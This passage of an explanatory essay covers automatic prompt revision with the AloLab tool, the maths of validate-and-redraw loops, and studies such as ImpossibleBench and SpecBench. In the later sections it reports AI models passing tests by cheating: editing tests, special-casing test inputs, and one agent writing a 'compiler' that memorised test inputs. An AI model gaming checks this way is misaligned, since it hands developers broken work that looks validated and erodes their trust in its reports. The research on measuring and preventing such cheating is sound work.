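If most outputs contain the same error, changing the prompt once is cheaper than repairing every output. *When Correct Isn't Usable* tests a program called AloLab that makes such changes automatically. The model answers a set of mathematics problems, and ordinary code records which answers are correct and which are valid JSON. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then looks for patterns in the failures and rewrites the prompt. After three rewrites, AloLab keeps the version that did best on a separate set of problems. These are the shares of answers that were both correct and in usable JSON, with averages over five runs for AloLab:

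| Model | School problems: simple prompt | School problems: AloLab | Competition problems: simple prompt | Competition problems: AloLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 84.2% | 8.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 87.4% | 0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 85.8% | 0% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 95.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

Gemma and GPT-4o scored zero with the simple prompt because they put every answer in a code fence. Retrying with the same prompt would not have helped. An instruction not to use fences solved the problem, and a few lines of code would have solved it too. When the researchers used a more tolerant parser on the original answers to the school problems, 88.4% of Gemma's and 95.7% of GPT-4o's were correct, slightly more than after AloLab's revisions. The rise from 0% therefore makes AloLab look more necessary than it was. The researchers work at Alomana,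 the company that developed it.

Llama's trouble with the competition problems is a better argument for changing the prompt. The simple prompt suggested LaTeX, which writes formulas with backslashes. Backslashes have a special meaning in JSON, so many answers did not parse. AloLab's new prompt specified plain text such as "3/4", and the share of valid JSON rose from 47.4% to 77.9%.

Automatic revision can also fail. In two of five runs on the competition problems, Qwen ended up writing answers that the parser could not read, and its score was near zero. When the weaker Claude 3 Haiku rewrote Llama's prompts for the school problems, three of five runs produced prompts that scored below 50%. Developers therefore have to test a revised prompt before using it. Even with AloLab's prompts, models sometimes copied a correct result wrongly into the answer field, which accounted for 1.5% to 1.8% of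 the remaining failures.

### What filtering leaves

Even a loop that always ends with an accepted output can't remove errors that the validator doesn't see. Suppose 82% of a model's outputs are right, 10% have an error that the validator detects, and 8% have an error that it can't detect. The program rejects the 10% and draws new outputs until the validator accepts one. If each new draw has the same three probabilities, the share of wrong outputs at the end is

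$$0.08 \times (1 + 0.1 + 0.1^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.08}{0.90} = 8.9\%$$

Filtering has halved the errors, from 18% to 8.9%, but the validator can't detect any of those that remain. The share of undetectable errors has risen slightly from the original 8% because some of the replacements contain them too. Iyengar shows more generally that with unlimited draws, the share of correct answers approaches the share of accepted outputs that are correct, here 0.82/0.90 = 91.1%. If the validator also raises false alarms on 5% of the correct outputs, the final error rate rises to 0.08/0.859 = 9.3%.

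The calculation assumes independence: an output's rejection must tell us nothing about the next draw. In practice a rejection often means that the prompt is hard. In the table below, the overall probabilities are the same as before, but a fifth of the prompts are hard:

| Prompts | Right | Detectable error | Undetectable error | Wrong after redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (80%) | 95% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
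| Hard (20%) | 30% | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| All | 82% | 10% | 8% | 12.1% |

The program now redraws mostly on hard prompts, where half of the outputs that pass are wrong, so the final error rate is 12.1%. If the developer sent rejected outputs to a person instead of redrawing them, 8.9% of the accepted outputs would be wrong, whether or not the draws were independent.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes the same effect with real programs and tests. A model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts. On the hard tasks that remain, a faulty program is more likely to pass the tests. Once the researchers assigned a penalty to such programs, further attempts soon did more harm than good.

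### Passing the tests without doing the task

A repair loop can do worse than random redrawing because it shows the model what the validator checks. The model may then correct the error or only make it undetectable. In the worst case, all the detectable errors in the example above would become undetectable, so every output would pass but 18% would still be wrong.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models pass tests by violating the task description. They changed the tests in coding benchmarks to contradict the description, and told the models to follow the description and to stop and report any faulty test. A program that follows the description must fail, so every pass counts as cheating. On realistic software tasks with a single altered test value, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Some models changed the tests, and others wrote code that handled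 the test cases differently from other inputs.

Feedback after failed attempts raised the average pass rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the impossible ones from 33% to 38%. Few real tasks have contradictory tests, so these figures don't show that repair loops do more harm than good, but they do suggest letting the model stop without passing the tests. When the models could end the loop by asking for a person to intervene, GPT-5's cheating rate on one version of the tasks fell from 54% to 9%. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

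Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts at impossible coding tasks, and they reported the contradictory test in 238. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its 120 attempts. It had never chosen the shortcut when asked about 200 hypothetical dilemmas, so a developer can't find out how a model will behave when its output is validated by asking it.

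Another approach is to look for contradictions between the task description and the tests before the model starts. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) has a model translate the description into Lean without seeing the tests, and then translates the tests separately. If the two conflict, Lean can certify that no program satisfies both translations. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the tool certified 51.1% of the conflicts in altered software tasks and wrongly reported a conflict in 6.0% of unaltered ones. As with mathematical theorems, a certificate is reliable only if the translation is faithful, and a manual check found 52 of 60 certificates faithful.

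Developers can also keep some tests hidden from the model. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, such as writing a database, with visible tests for each feature and hidden tests that combined the same features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but with Claude Code the pass rate on the hidden ones was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The researchers call this whole gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent pursues the test score instead of the goal. That seems too strong, since an agent that tried and failed to make the features work together would show the same gap. In at least one clear case, though, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had simply memorised the test inputs. Giving the agents more steps did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.
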